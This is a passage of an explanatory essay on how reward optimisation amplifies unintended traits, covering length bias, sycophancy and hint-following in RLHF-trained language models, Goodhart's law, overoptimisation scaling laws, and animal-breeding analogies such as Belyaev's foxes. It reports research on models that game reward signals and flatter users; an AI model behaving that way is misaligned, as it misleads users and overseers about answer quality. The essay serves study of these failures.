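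Zhao, Cai and colleagues measured the extent of this in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), using human comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. People had preferred the longer response in 58% of the test pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer one would match the human choice 58% of the time. The researchers trained standard reward models from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, as well as versions that kept the reward from tracking length. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the human choice.

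| Reward model | All pairs | People preferred the longer response | People preferred the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 70% | 81% | 57% |
| Gemma, standard | 66% | 81% | 48% |
| Qwen, corrected for length | 70% | 74% | 66% |
| Gemma, corrected for length | 67% | 69% | 66% |

When people preferred the shorter response, the standard Gemma model agreed with them less than half the time. This is hard to see in its overall accuracy, because people preferred the longer response in most pairs. The correction changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point in either model, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to choose one version over the other.

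A skew of 58 to 42 sounds slight, but optimisation can enlarge it. A reward model that read nothing except which response was longer would fit these choices by giving the longer one a lead of 0.32. Starting from an even split between a long and a short response, the exact solution for KL-penalised training gives the long one 58% of the probability at $\beta=1$, 83% at $\beta=5$ and 96% at $\beta=10$. (Real reward models also respond to content, and the lead varies from pair to pair.)

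Zhao and colleagues then used their reward models to relabel 8,000 pairs of responses, and trained language models on the labels by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model directly to favour the preferred response in each pair. Answers averaged 254 tokens after training with labels from the standard Qwen reward model, and 174 with labels from the corrected one. For Gemma, the averages were 267 and 189. The longer answers did not seem to be better. When GPT-4 judged the outputs, with an adjustment for its bias towards length, the models with shorter answers won more often against a common baseline.

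Selecting from a fixed pool had a smaller effect. When the researchers drew eight responses and kept the one with the highest reward, the standard Qwen reward model picked answers averaging 148 tokens and the corrected one picked answers averaging 125. The difference was 23 tokens, compared with 80 after DPO. Even with the corrected reward model, the DPO-trained model wrote longer answers than best-of-eight selection produced. Some of the length probably came from DPO itself, since earlier researchers have traced a dependence on length to the method. The study compares only finished models, so it doesn't show how answers lengthened during training.

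Part of the reward for length may be legitimate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often want detail and that some prompts explicitly ask for it. In their fitted curve, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. The curve would have this shape if very short answers often leave out something useful, but a crude preference for length that stops above a certain point could also produce it. Telling the two explanations apart would require padding answers without adding information and scoring them again.

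Layout can act as a similar cue. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models favour particular formats, such as numbered lists and tables. A list may help readers follow instructions, but a reward model that has learned to score lists highly may also do so in answers where they don't help. Shapira and colleagues raise the same concern about assertive, positive or unhedged writing, though they did not measure its effect.

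### What the objective leaves out

A perfectly measured objective can still be linked to an unwanted trait if it omits something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with $L$ attributes, all of which people want more of. Limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The designer supplies a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and an optimiser keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

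If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it would free resources that the optimiser could use to increase an attribute in the proxy, so the proxy would rise and the process would not have finished. The optimiser doesn't need any tendency to reduce omitted attributes for their own sake, because lowering them allows a higher score under the shared limit.

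Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

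| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises the true value. Revenue and engagement start low, so a small amount of the shared budget raises them seven times as much as it would raise diversity or well-being. The true value peaks when all four attributes are at 5, where they give equal returns. Beyond that point, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. The last step adds about 0.1 to the proxy and lowers the true value by nearly 2.

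The loss here is modest because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation can push the true value below any given level under two conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and any sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can help satisfy the second condition, since each further increase in a measured attribute then offsets less of the loss.

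This result also depends on competition between the attributes and on an optimiser that never stops. If revenue could grow without taking anything from well-being, optimising revenue wouldn't force well-being down. A KL penalty or an early end to training could stop the process near the top of the curve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete proxy can guarantee improvement close to the starting point, as long as it contains the attributes with the highest returns at that point and the optimiser doesn't waste resources.

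For language models, a limit on answer length could create such competition. Suppose a developer caps answers at 200 words and rewards the number of correct facts. A warning about side effects takes up space that could hold another fact, so answers without warnings will tend to score higher, even though nobody judged warnings to be bad and the reward counts facts accurately.

Economists had described this kind of competition in employment. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered workers whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. If the tasks compete for a worker's time and attention, paying for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed wage can then work better than a bonus for measured results.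 The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a teacher may care about pupils' curiosity regardless of pay, while the optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model responds only to its proxy.

### A shortcut that often earns a correct reward

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice sums such as $(36+22)\times 6$, rewarding only correct answers. Five training conditions included suggested answers, or hints, that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a sixth had no hints. They ran each condition three times. Within each set of runs, all conditions used the same sums, so the reliability of the hints is the most likely explanation for any large difference between conditions.

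The task made honest calculation difficult, while copying the hint required no arithmetic. The wrong options were all within 20 of the correct one, so a rough estimate would often not be enough to identify it. Responses could contain at most 16 tokens, which left almost no room for working.

To test whether a model was following hints, the researchers used 512 further questions, each with two wrong hints. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named that option than when it named another wrong option. This comparison prevents a model that guesses at random, or always picks the same letter, from appearing to follow hints.

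Some arithmetic explains why the reliability of the hints mattered. Suppose that a model starts by choosing options at random. If the hint is right, a response that matches it earns 1 and any other response earns 0. If the hint is wrong, a matching response earns 0, while the others are right a third of the time. When hints are right with probability $h$, the average advantage of matching them is

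$$h-\frac{1-h}{3}=\frac{4h-1}{3},$$

which is positive only if hints are right more than 25% of the time. The table sets this advantage beside what Soubki and colleagues observed at the end of training.

| Hints right in training | Starting reward advantage of matching the hint | Response to wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.20 | Almost no effect |
| 25% | 0 | Almost no effect |
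| 50% | 0.33 | Followed almost all |
| 75% | 0.67 | Followed almost all |
| 90% | 0.87 | Followed almost all |

Models in the 10% condition could have gained a little by avoiding the hint, since a random choice among the other three options would be right 30% of the time. They showed no clear sign of learning to do so.

In the three conditions where the habit became established, following the hint was itself a way to earn reward, unlike the trait in the researchers' simulation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a correct reward can strengthen an unintended habit, but it provides little evidence about traits that accompany success without contributing to it.

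Soubki and colleagues call the habit of trusting hints sycophancy, though trusting a source that is right 90% of the time is sensible for anyone who can't do the sum. The habit became a fault in the test, where all the hints were wrong, and it persisted even though the phrases introducing them had not appeared in training.

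## Does stronger optimisation always make the unwanted trait grow?

Stronger optimisation can make an unwanted trait more or less common, depending on whether the reward favours responses with or without it. The direction can also change as optimisation gets stronger, because the outcome then depends less on how typical responses score and more on which few responses score highest.

Shapira and colleagues tested the first of these claims on sycophancy. They split the prompts from their reward-model test by whether agreement or correction had earned the higher average reward. They then generated N answers to each prompt with a different model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The prompts included no instruction to agree or correct, and the researchers kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. As N grew,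 the chosen answers endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement had earned the higher reward, and less often where correction had.

Some match was likely because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. But the sorting used staged responses from other models, and it still predicted how this model's ordinary answers would shift. A developer could use this measurement as a warning before optimisation begins.

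Shapira and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with a version that had gone on to reinforcement learning. That version was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts, which may seem odd, since the reward models they tested favoured correction on 60–70% of prompts. But the overall change depends on the size of the shifts as well as their number. If agreement rose by 20 points on 35% of prompts and fell by 5 points on the rest, it would rise by almost 4 points overall. (This comparison involved only one pair of models, so it is weak evidence about RLHF in general.)

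### How a few high scores reverse the direction

Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample to show that average rewards don't always determine whether a trait grows or shrinks. Suppose every agreeing response gets a reward of 1, while nearly all corrections get 0 and a small fraction get much more. If 1% of corrections get 5, corrections average only 0.05, so weak optimisation favours agreement. The table applies the exact solution for KL-penalised training to these numbers, starting from an even split between agreement and correction.

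| Optimisation pressure | Average weight of agreeing responses | Average weight of corrections | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0$ | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 1.65 | 1.11 | 60% |
| $\beta=1$ | 2.72 | 2.47 | 52% |
| $\beta=2$ | 7.39 | 221 | 3% |

At $\beta=2$, each of the rare corrections has a weight of about 22,000, which outweighs everything else. With best-of-N, the reversal comes much later. Agreement rises to about 96% at N = 8 and falls back to half only around N = 140, because best-of-N depends only on rank, so a reward of 5 counts for no more than a reward of 1.1 would.

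The reversal is welcome here, but it could also go the other way. If the rare top scorers were sycophantic, strong optimisation would increase sycophancy even though the average reward favoured correction. A check on averages could easily miss this. A sample of 64 corrections, as in the measurements by Shapira and colleagues, has a 53% chance of containing none of the kind that makes up 1% of them.

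The extremes can matter even without such outliers. Suppose responses with and without a trait earn the same average reward and both sets of rewards follow bell curves, but the standard deviation is 1.5 with the trait and 1 without it. A trait that starts at 50% reaches 65% at $\beta=1$ and 92% at $\beta=2$, even though its only effect on the reward is to make it more variable.

### Goodhart's law

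A proxy that works well under light optimisation pressure and badly under heavy pressure is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

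In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that this sentence combines. The table's descriptions draw on *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theory paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, and on *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). The last column applies each mechanism to traits.

| Variant | Mechanism | Effect on traits |
|---|---|---|
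| Regressional | The proxy reflects the goal plus something else, so selecting for high scores also selects for the something else. | Amplifies traits that add to the score, even under light pressure |
| Extremal | Strong selection reaches unusual options, where the proxy and the goal are related differently. | Amplifies the traits of the top scorers, including traits that lighter selection reduced |
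| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal, so raising the proxy need not raise the goal. | Amplifies the trait that serves to raise the proxy |
| Adversarial | An agent with aims of its own games the proxy. | Amplifies whatever fools the scorer, if the agent is capable enough |

All four kinds of Goodhart's law can therefore amplify a trait, but regressional Goodhart does not always do so. If the proxy differs from the goal only by chance, such as when a rater clicks the wrong button, selection favours lucky responses, which may have nothing else in common. If the difference comes from a property like length, selection makes responses longer.

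*Embedded Agency* illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The team gets tall players who are less skilled than it expected from their height, but it can allow for this in advance if it knows how loosely height predicts skill. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes once selection goes beyond the observed range.

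A trait can also grow when Goodhart's law does not apply, as in the simulation where only quality earned reward. Goodhart's law concerns what happens to the goal, and a trait can spread whether results on the goal get better or worse.

### Three responses under increasing pressure

In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), a reward helps at first and then does harm. A model can give three responses to a prompt, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to a spurious feature (say, flattery). The responses score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 for flattery, so their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst response has the highest reward, by a small margin.

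Suppose the model starts by giving the good response 50% of the time, the middling one 45% and the flattering one 5%. Gans starts the flattering one at 2%, which delays the harm. Gans expresses optimisation pressure as a temperature, which is $1/\beta$ in the notation used so far, so a lower temperature means stronger optimisation.

| Temperature | $\beta$ | Good response | Flattering response | Average reward | Average quality |
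|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 74% | 9% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 58% | 42% | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 15% | 85% | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Quality first rises because the middling response has a reward 0.14 below the good one's, and even moderate optimisation removes most of its probability. The flattering response's reward is only 0.02 above the good one's, so it gains slowly. Its odds relative to the good response grow by a factor of 1.2 at $\beta=10$, 7.4 at $\beta=100$ and 55 at $\beta=200$. Average quality peaks at about 0.82, near $\beta=22$, and drops below its starting level near $\beta=77$. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would miss the decline in quality.

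The flattering response becomes more common at every step, but other traits can rise and then fall. If only the good response includes its working, the share of responses with working rises from 50% to about 84% and then falls to 15%. A developer who tested only light training would wrongly expect heavy training to increase that share too.

Best-of-N does harm sooner here because it picks the flattering response over the others no matter how small that response's lead is. Average quality peaks at 0.80 with N = 3 and is below its starting level by N = 8.

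The usual check on a proxy, its correlation with quality, would not have revealed the problem either. Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.72 among the model's starting responses, because the flattering response is too rare to lower it much.

### The rise and fall in reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements at every stage of optimisation would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

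$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and how much data it learned from. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The whole gain is gone when $d$ is $e$ times larger, or at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. At twice the KL of the peak, 92% of the gain remains, so on this curve going slightly too far costs little. Researchers call the decline reward overoptimisation.

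The curve also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, and found that its error was about half that of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so the over-optimised models were probably exploiting other features as well.

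Newer work still finds that performance can stall or fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their revised law also includes the amount of preference data the proxy learned from, and it accounts for nearly all the variation in their measurements (R² of 97–99%). It held for both best-of-N and the exponential reweighting used above.

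*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score beat answer-only versions on validation tests. However, this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers optimise a policy against these models. Evidently, a reward model that is better at judging ordinary responses is not necessarily better at judging those produced by optimisation. The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback can slow overoptimisation, though the benefit is smaller each time.

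These experiments are good evidence that optimising against a weaker copy of a judge (the gold model) can eventually lower the judge's score. They are less informative about traits that both the judge and the copy reward. If the judge gives higher scores to agreement, growing sycophancy raises the gold score and looks like improvement.

### Heavy-tailed error

Whether strong selection still finds good options depends largely on how often the proxy's error is very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error, and mostly assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. They then examine what happens to the options with the highest $M$ as a smaller fraction is selected.

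In this example, the options' true values range from 0 to 1, and a selector accepts only options whose measured score is above a threshold. The table shows how many times as likely the selector is to accept an option worth 1 as an option worth 0, for three kinds of measurement error.

| Error | Bar at 2 | Bar at 5 | Bar at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 110 | 15,000 |
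| Exponential, average 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density falling as $x^{-3.5}$ from 1 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

With normal error, as the bar rises, a worthless option becomes less and less likely to get the extra luck it needs, so stricter selection keeps helping. With exponential error, that extra luck is equally likely at any height. The average true value settles at 0.58, compared with 0.5 without selection, and further strictness doesn't change it. With power-law error, huge errors are common enough that almost any option that clears a high bar does so by luck. The average true value first rises and then falls back towards 0.5.

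El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the Goodhart effect weak when the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the top options, and strong when it turns negative. With normal distributions, they call the effect very weak because the correlation fades extremely slowly. That label can mislead a developer who cares about results, because the average true value keeps rising even as the correlation fades.

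El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for how strictly to select when the error follows a power law. If the proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, a selector should take no less than roughly the top half. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely taking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. However, this rule comes from the case where the goal has a fixed maximum. When they let the goal have a long tail too, with error small enough that the rule would set the limit near the top 1 in 256, harm began only around the top 1 in 4 million.

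*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies can reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model, even with a KL penalty meant to keep them close to it. This is possible because shifting a small amount of probability onto outputs with extreme rewards adds very little to the KL divergence, however extreme those rewards are.

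Suppose the chance of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^2$, so that one response in a trillion has a reward of a million or more. Moving 0.1% of the probability onto those responses gives a KL of about 0.02, roughly a tenth of the KL from changing an even split to 80–20. It adds at least 1,000 to the average reward and leaves the other 99.9% of responses unchanged. If the chance of a reward above $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, the best response in a trillion would have a reward of about 28, and the same shift would add only 0.03 to the average.

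Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, and their results were consistent with light-tailed error. They prove that when error is light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world.

### When strong optimisation stays benign

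In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, the most favourable case is a goal with a long tail and an error with a thinner one. The highest scores then come mostly from options that are exceptional on the goal itself. Stricter selection therefore makes the proxy more trustworthy, with the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options approaching 1.

Light tails are not enough to prevent harm if the error depends on the kind of response. In the three-response example, all the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so there are no extreme scores. But the reward is 0.28 too low for the good response and 0.24 too high for the flattering one. Optimisation does harm because the largest overstatement falls on the worst response.

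El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case of such a dependence, using a proxy whose error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the goal falls without limit. Checking the error's average and variance would not reveal the problem. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalise the law without assuming that the error and the goal are independent.

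El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a less contrived example, a simulated recommender that adjusts its content to a user's feedback. The test used to choose among versions of the recommender underestimated how strongly past content changes what the user asks for. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8, yet the version with the best test score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems, but many people who choose metrics would be satisfied with a correlation of 0.8.

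Wang and colleagues call the eventual fall in quality a "structural guarantee" when developers optimise a simplified objective. The theory doesn't support a guarantee that broad, because quality can keep rising or level off if the error in the reward is thin-tailed and independent of quality. Developers need to know which responses earn the very highest rewards, and a random sample will contain few of them.

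## What do animal breeding and social media feeds show?

Animal breeders changed traits by accident long before AI developers did. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin warned that anyone who keeps selecting one peculiarity will almost certainly alter other parts of the animal, "owing to the mysterious laws of correlation". He noted, for example, that pigeons with short beaks have small feet. Writers on AI now use such cases. Soubki and colleagues introduce their work on language models with the widowbird's tail and end with a Russian experiment on tame foxes. Both cases support the comparison with AI less well than the usual accounts suggest, while hens and social media feeds provide firmer evidence for parts of it.

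### The breeder's formula

Correlated response is the change in one trait when breeders select on another. If a breeder selects on trait X and ignores trait Y, the expected change in Y per generation, in standard deviations of Y, is

$$CR_Y = i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r_G.$$

The selection intensity $i$ is how many standard deviations above average the chosen parents are in X. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents can pass on. The formula uses its square root for each trait. The genetic correlation $r_G$ measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together.

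Suppose the breeder keeps the top fifth of animals, which gives a selection intensity of about 1.4, and that $h_X=0.6$, $h_Y=0.5$ and $r_G=0.3$. Part of the parents' lead in X comes from luck or good feeding, so they lead by only $1.4\times0.6=0.84$ standard deviations in the inherited part of X. Because the genetic correlation is 0.3, they lead by about 0.25 standard deviations in the inherited part of Y. The inherited part of Y has half the standard deviation of Y itself, so the offspring gain about 0.13 standard deviations of Y. They gain about 0.50 standard deviations of X, roughly four times as much.

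If nothing changed for 20 generations, Y would rise by about 2.5 standard deviations, and the average animal would have a higher Y than 99% of the original population. But X would move by ten standard deviations under the same assumption, and selection on that scale usually changes the quantities in the formula. If the genetic correlation halved every ten generations, for example, Y would rise by about 1.4 standard deviations instead.

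Genetic correlations have two main sources: pleiotropy, where one gene affects both traits, and linkage, where separate genes lie close together on a chromosome and so tend to be inherited together. Linkage weakens as chromosomes exchange segments between generations. If two genes have a 1% chance of separating each generation, 82% of their association remains after 20 generations, but with a 10% chance only 12% remains. Correlations caused by pleiotropy don't weaken in this way. Breeders can test how tightly two traits are tied by selecting for one without the other. In the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, they have changed the sizes of different eyespots independently, but have not managed to do the same with the colours.

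### Separating direct from indirect selection

Successful animals often differ from the rest in many traits, and the formula doesn't reveal which of them helped. In 1983 Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed using multiple regression to find out. Let $S_X$ and $S_Y$ be the amounts by which successful parents exceed the average in two traits, in standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the traits in the whole population. The selection gradients are

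$$b_X=\frac{S_X-\rho S_Y}{1-\rho^2},\qquad b_Y=\frac{S_Y-\rho S_X}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Each gradient estimates how much success changes with one trait when the other stays the same. If successful parents lead by 0.5 in X and 0.25 in Y, and $\rho$ is 0.5, then $b_X$ is 0.5 and $b_Y$ is zero, so the lead in Y is entirely a by-product of the lead in X. If the lead in Y were 0.4, $b_Y$ would be 0.2, which would suggest that Y contributed to success independently of X.

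The next generation's change in Y then has two parts:

$$\Delta Y=G_{YX}\,b_X+G_{YY}\,b_Y,$$

where $G_{YY}$ is the inherited variance of Y and $G_{YX}$ is its inherited covariance with X. The first part is the correlated response, and the second is the response to selection on Y itself. A developer could likewise regress a reward on length, flattery and correctness. In both settings, however, the method can mislead if it omits something that matters. If healthy birds have long tails and attract mates by their vigour, a regression without a measure of health will credit the tail.

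Malte Andersson's 1982 widowbird study avoided this problem by changing only the trait. He trimmed the tail feathers of some males and glued the trimmings to the tails of others. The males with lengthened tails had more mating success, while those with shortened tails held their territories for just as long. So long tails apparently helped males attract females, not keep their territories.

Soubki and colleagues object that artificially lengthening a male widowbird's tail doesn't mean he will have more surviving descendants. But the extra mates he attracts would give him more descendants unless the extra broods failed, and the researchers cite no evidence that they did. The widowbird's tail is therefore a poor example of a trait that merely accompanies success. It is more like answer length under a reward model that favours long answers, since a glued-on tail attracts mates without making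 the male any healthier.

### What the tame foxes show

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, to test whether selecting for tameness alone could produce the other features common in domestic animals. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the procedure and the results of the experiment's first 40 years. Experimenters offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. They did not train the foxes. In the later years they typically let no more than 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed.

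By the tenth generation, 18% of pups were in the tamest class, which sought human contact and licked experimenters as dogs do. By the time Trut wrote, after 30 to 35 generations, 70–80% were in that class. She also reports that white patches, floppy ears and rolled tails appeared from the eighth to tenth generations, and shorter legs and tails after 15 to 20.

Belyaev's explanation was large-scale pleiotropy. He believed that the genes controlling fear and aggression also regulate hormones that guide an animal's development, so selecting on behaviour would disturb those hormones too. Stress hormone levels fit this idea. After 12 generations, the resting level in the tame foxes was slightly more than half that of a control group, and by 28 to 30 generations it had halved again.

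*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the founders of Belyaev's fox experiment to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. In 1928 a promoter of the industry supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia. DNA from 24 of the experiment's foxes showed only Canadian maternal lineages. The Canadian farms already had unusually friendly foxes, foxes with white spots and the occasional floppy-eared adult, and their breeders had deliberately selected for unusual coats.

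This history undermines the claim that selection for tameness created these traits within ten generations. It does less to weaken the claim that selection can amplify unintended traits, because amplification requires the traits to exist already. Trut, too, wrote that the founders were tamer than wild foxes and that some of the new traits appeared at lower rates on commercial farms. The amplification claim depends on whether the traits became more common and whether they did so because they were linked to tameness. The table shows frequencies that Lord and colleagues compiled from earlier work on the experiment.

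| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes | Already present in Canada? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

White patches and curled tails were about ten times as common in the selected foxes as in the others. Floppy ears, perhaps the best-known result, were rare in both groups, at 23 in every 10,000 selected foxes and 17 in every 10,000 others. The original reports did not give the statistical significance of any of these differences.

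A small genetic correlation could account for the tails. If a tail curls whenever an underlying score passes a threshold, the score must shift by about one standard deviation for the share of curled tails to rise from 1% to 9%. The rate in the earlier example would produce that shift in eight generations, so a much weaker link would be enough over 30. But foxes also raise their tails when excited, and a tame fox may just be excited to see people. In that case, the tail is part of the behaviour the experimenters were selecting.

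The differences also have explanations that don't involve tameness. Lord and colleagues stress genetic drift, in which genes become more or less common by chance because few animals breed. The foxes went through at least three bottlenecks: when the Canadian farms began, when foxes went to Russia, and when Belyaev chose his founders. Trut had reported low inbreeding and regular crosses with foxes from commercial farms, which would have limited drift during the experiment but not before it. The experimenters could also see a fox's coat and tail while judging its behaviour. If they expected spotted foxes to be friendlier, they may have selected for spots without meaning to.

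One test is whether the tamer foxes within the selected population are also the ones with white patches. Lord and colleagues found no data showing such a link for white patches, tails or ears. A genetic mapping study of rats bred for tameness found that white spotting was not inherited together with less fearful behaviour. There is better evidence linking tameness to early breeding. Less fearful foxes bred earlier, and foxes that became more fearful with age no longer did so. Lord and colleagues suggest that this may be a direct effect of lower stress, since chronic stress limits reproduction in captivity.

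Several biologists defended the idea of a domestication syndrome, a set of traits that domestic animals tend to share. Wright and colleagues replied in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that Lord and colleagues' criteria were too restrictive and excluded features that nearly all domestic animals have. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, report Melinda Zeder's reply that finding the syndrome in the founding foxes can't show that it doesn't exist. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports that Trut also disputes the argument but acknowledges that some fur-farm foxes, under 10%, were not very fearful or aggressive.

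In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered that many comparisons behind the supposedly shared features use the wrong animals. One study of brain size, for instance, compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from the first domestic horses and so are not truly wild.

This dispute is largely about whether domestic species share a syndrome. Gleeson and Wilson believe they do, but attribute it to changes in reproduction, such as males no longer having to compete for mates. These changes could explain some differences between farmed and wild animals, but they don't explain as well why Belyaev's two groups of foxes differed, since both lived in captivity.

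Skull measurements also suggest that much of the change came before the experiment. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found a larger difference between the skulls of wild and farmed foxes than between those of selected and unselected farmed foxes. The researchers call the study preliminary because they had few skulls.

*The domestication of the larynx* (2024) repeats the standard story that white spots, floppy ears and curly tails appeared within six generations of selecting foxes for tameness alone, and that unusual dog-like traits are now widespread among the tame foxes. In Trut's account, the first new traits appeared in generations eight to ten and were still fairly rare after 30 generations. The experiment is strong evidence that selection can change behaviour quickly, but only suggestive evidence that white patches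 or floppy ears were by-products of selecting for tameness.

### Hens that harm their cage-mates

When several hens share a cage, one can lay well partly by taking food from the others or injuring them. A breeder who counts each hen's eggs measures her gain but not the losses she causes. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that geneticists therefore distinguish a gene's direct effect on the animal that carries it from its associative effect on other animals.

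In an invented example, an aggressive hen lays 10 more eggs than a placid one but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 3 fewer, so the cage's total falls by 14. A breeder who picks the best individual layers will favour aggression. If every hen in the cage becomes aggressive, each gains 10 eggs but loses 24 because of the other eight, and so lays 14 fewer than if all were placid.

The breeder can avoid this by selecting whole groups, as William Muir did with laying hens. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review, describes how he housed hens with the same father together in a nine-bird cage and kept or rejected each family based on the group's performance. Mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, when it was similar to that of unselected hens caged alone.

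These figures show that the breeder's choice of what to score can greatly affect survival. They don't show that selecting individuals had made earlier hens deadly. Testing that would require comparing lines selected individually and by group from the same starting stock. The conditions also seem to have been unusually harsh. Weeks, Lambton and Williams (2016), in *Implications for Welfare, Productivity and Sustainability of the Variation in Reported Levels*, combined data on 3,851 flocks. In producers' records for free-range flocks, mortality at 60 to 80 weeks of age averaged 10% and ranged from 0% to 69.3%. Muir's starting figure is close to the top of that range.

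Individual selection doesn't always raise mortality. *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production* (2025) describes an Egyptian experiment with 2,880 hens, in which researchers selected one line for egg number and another for egg weight over four generations. They ranked birds by estimated genetic merit and kept the top 10% of males and about 15% of females. Average mortality stayed below 5% in every generation, and neither line differed significantly from an unselected control. Four generations may be too few to reveal a small effect, and harm to cage-mates can appear only if the birds share cages.

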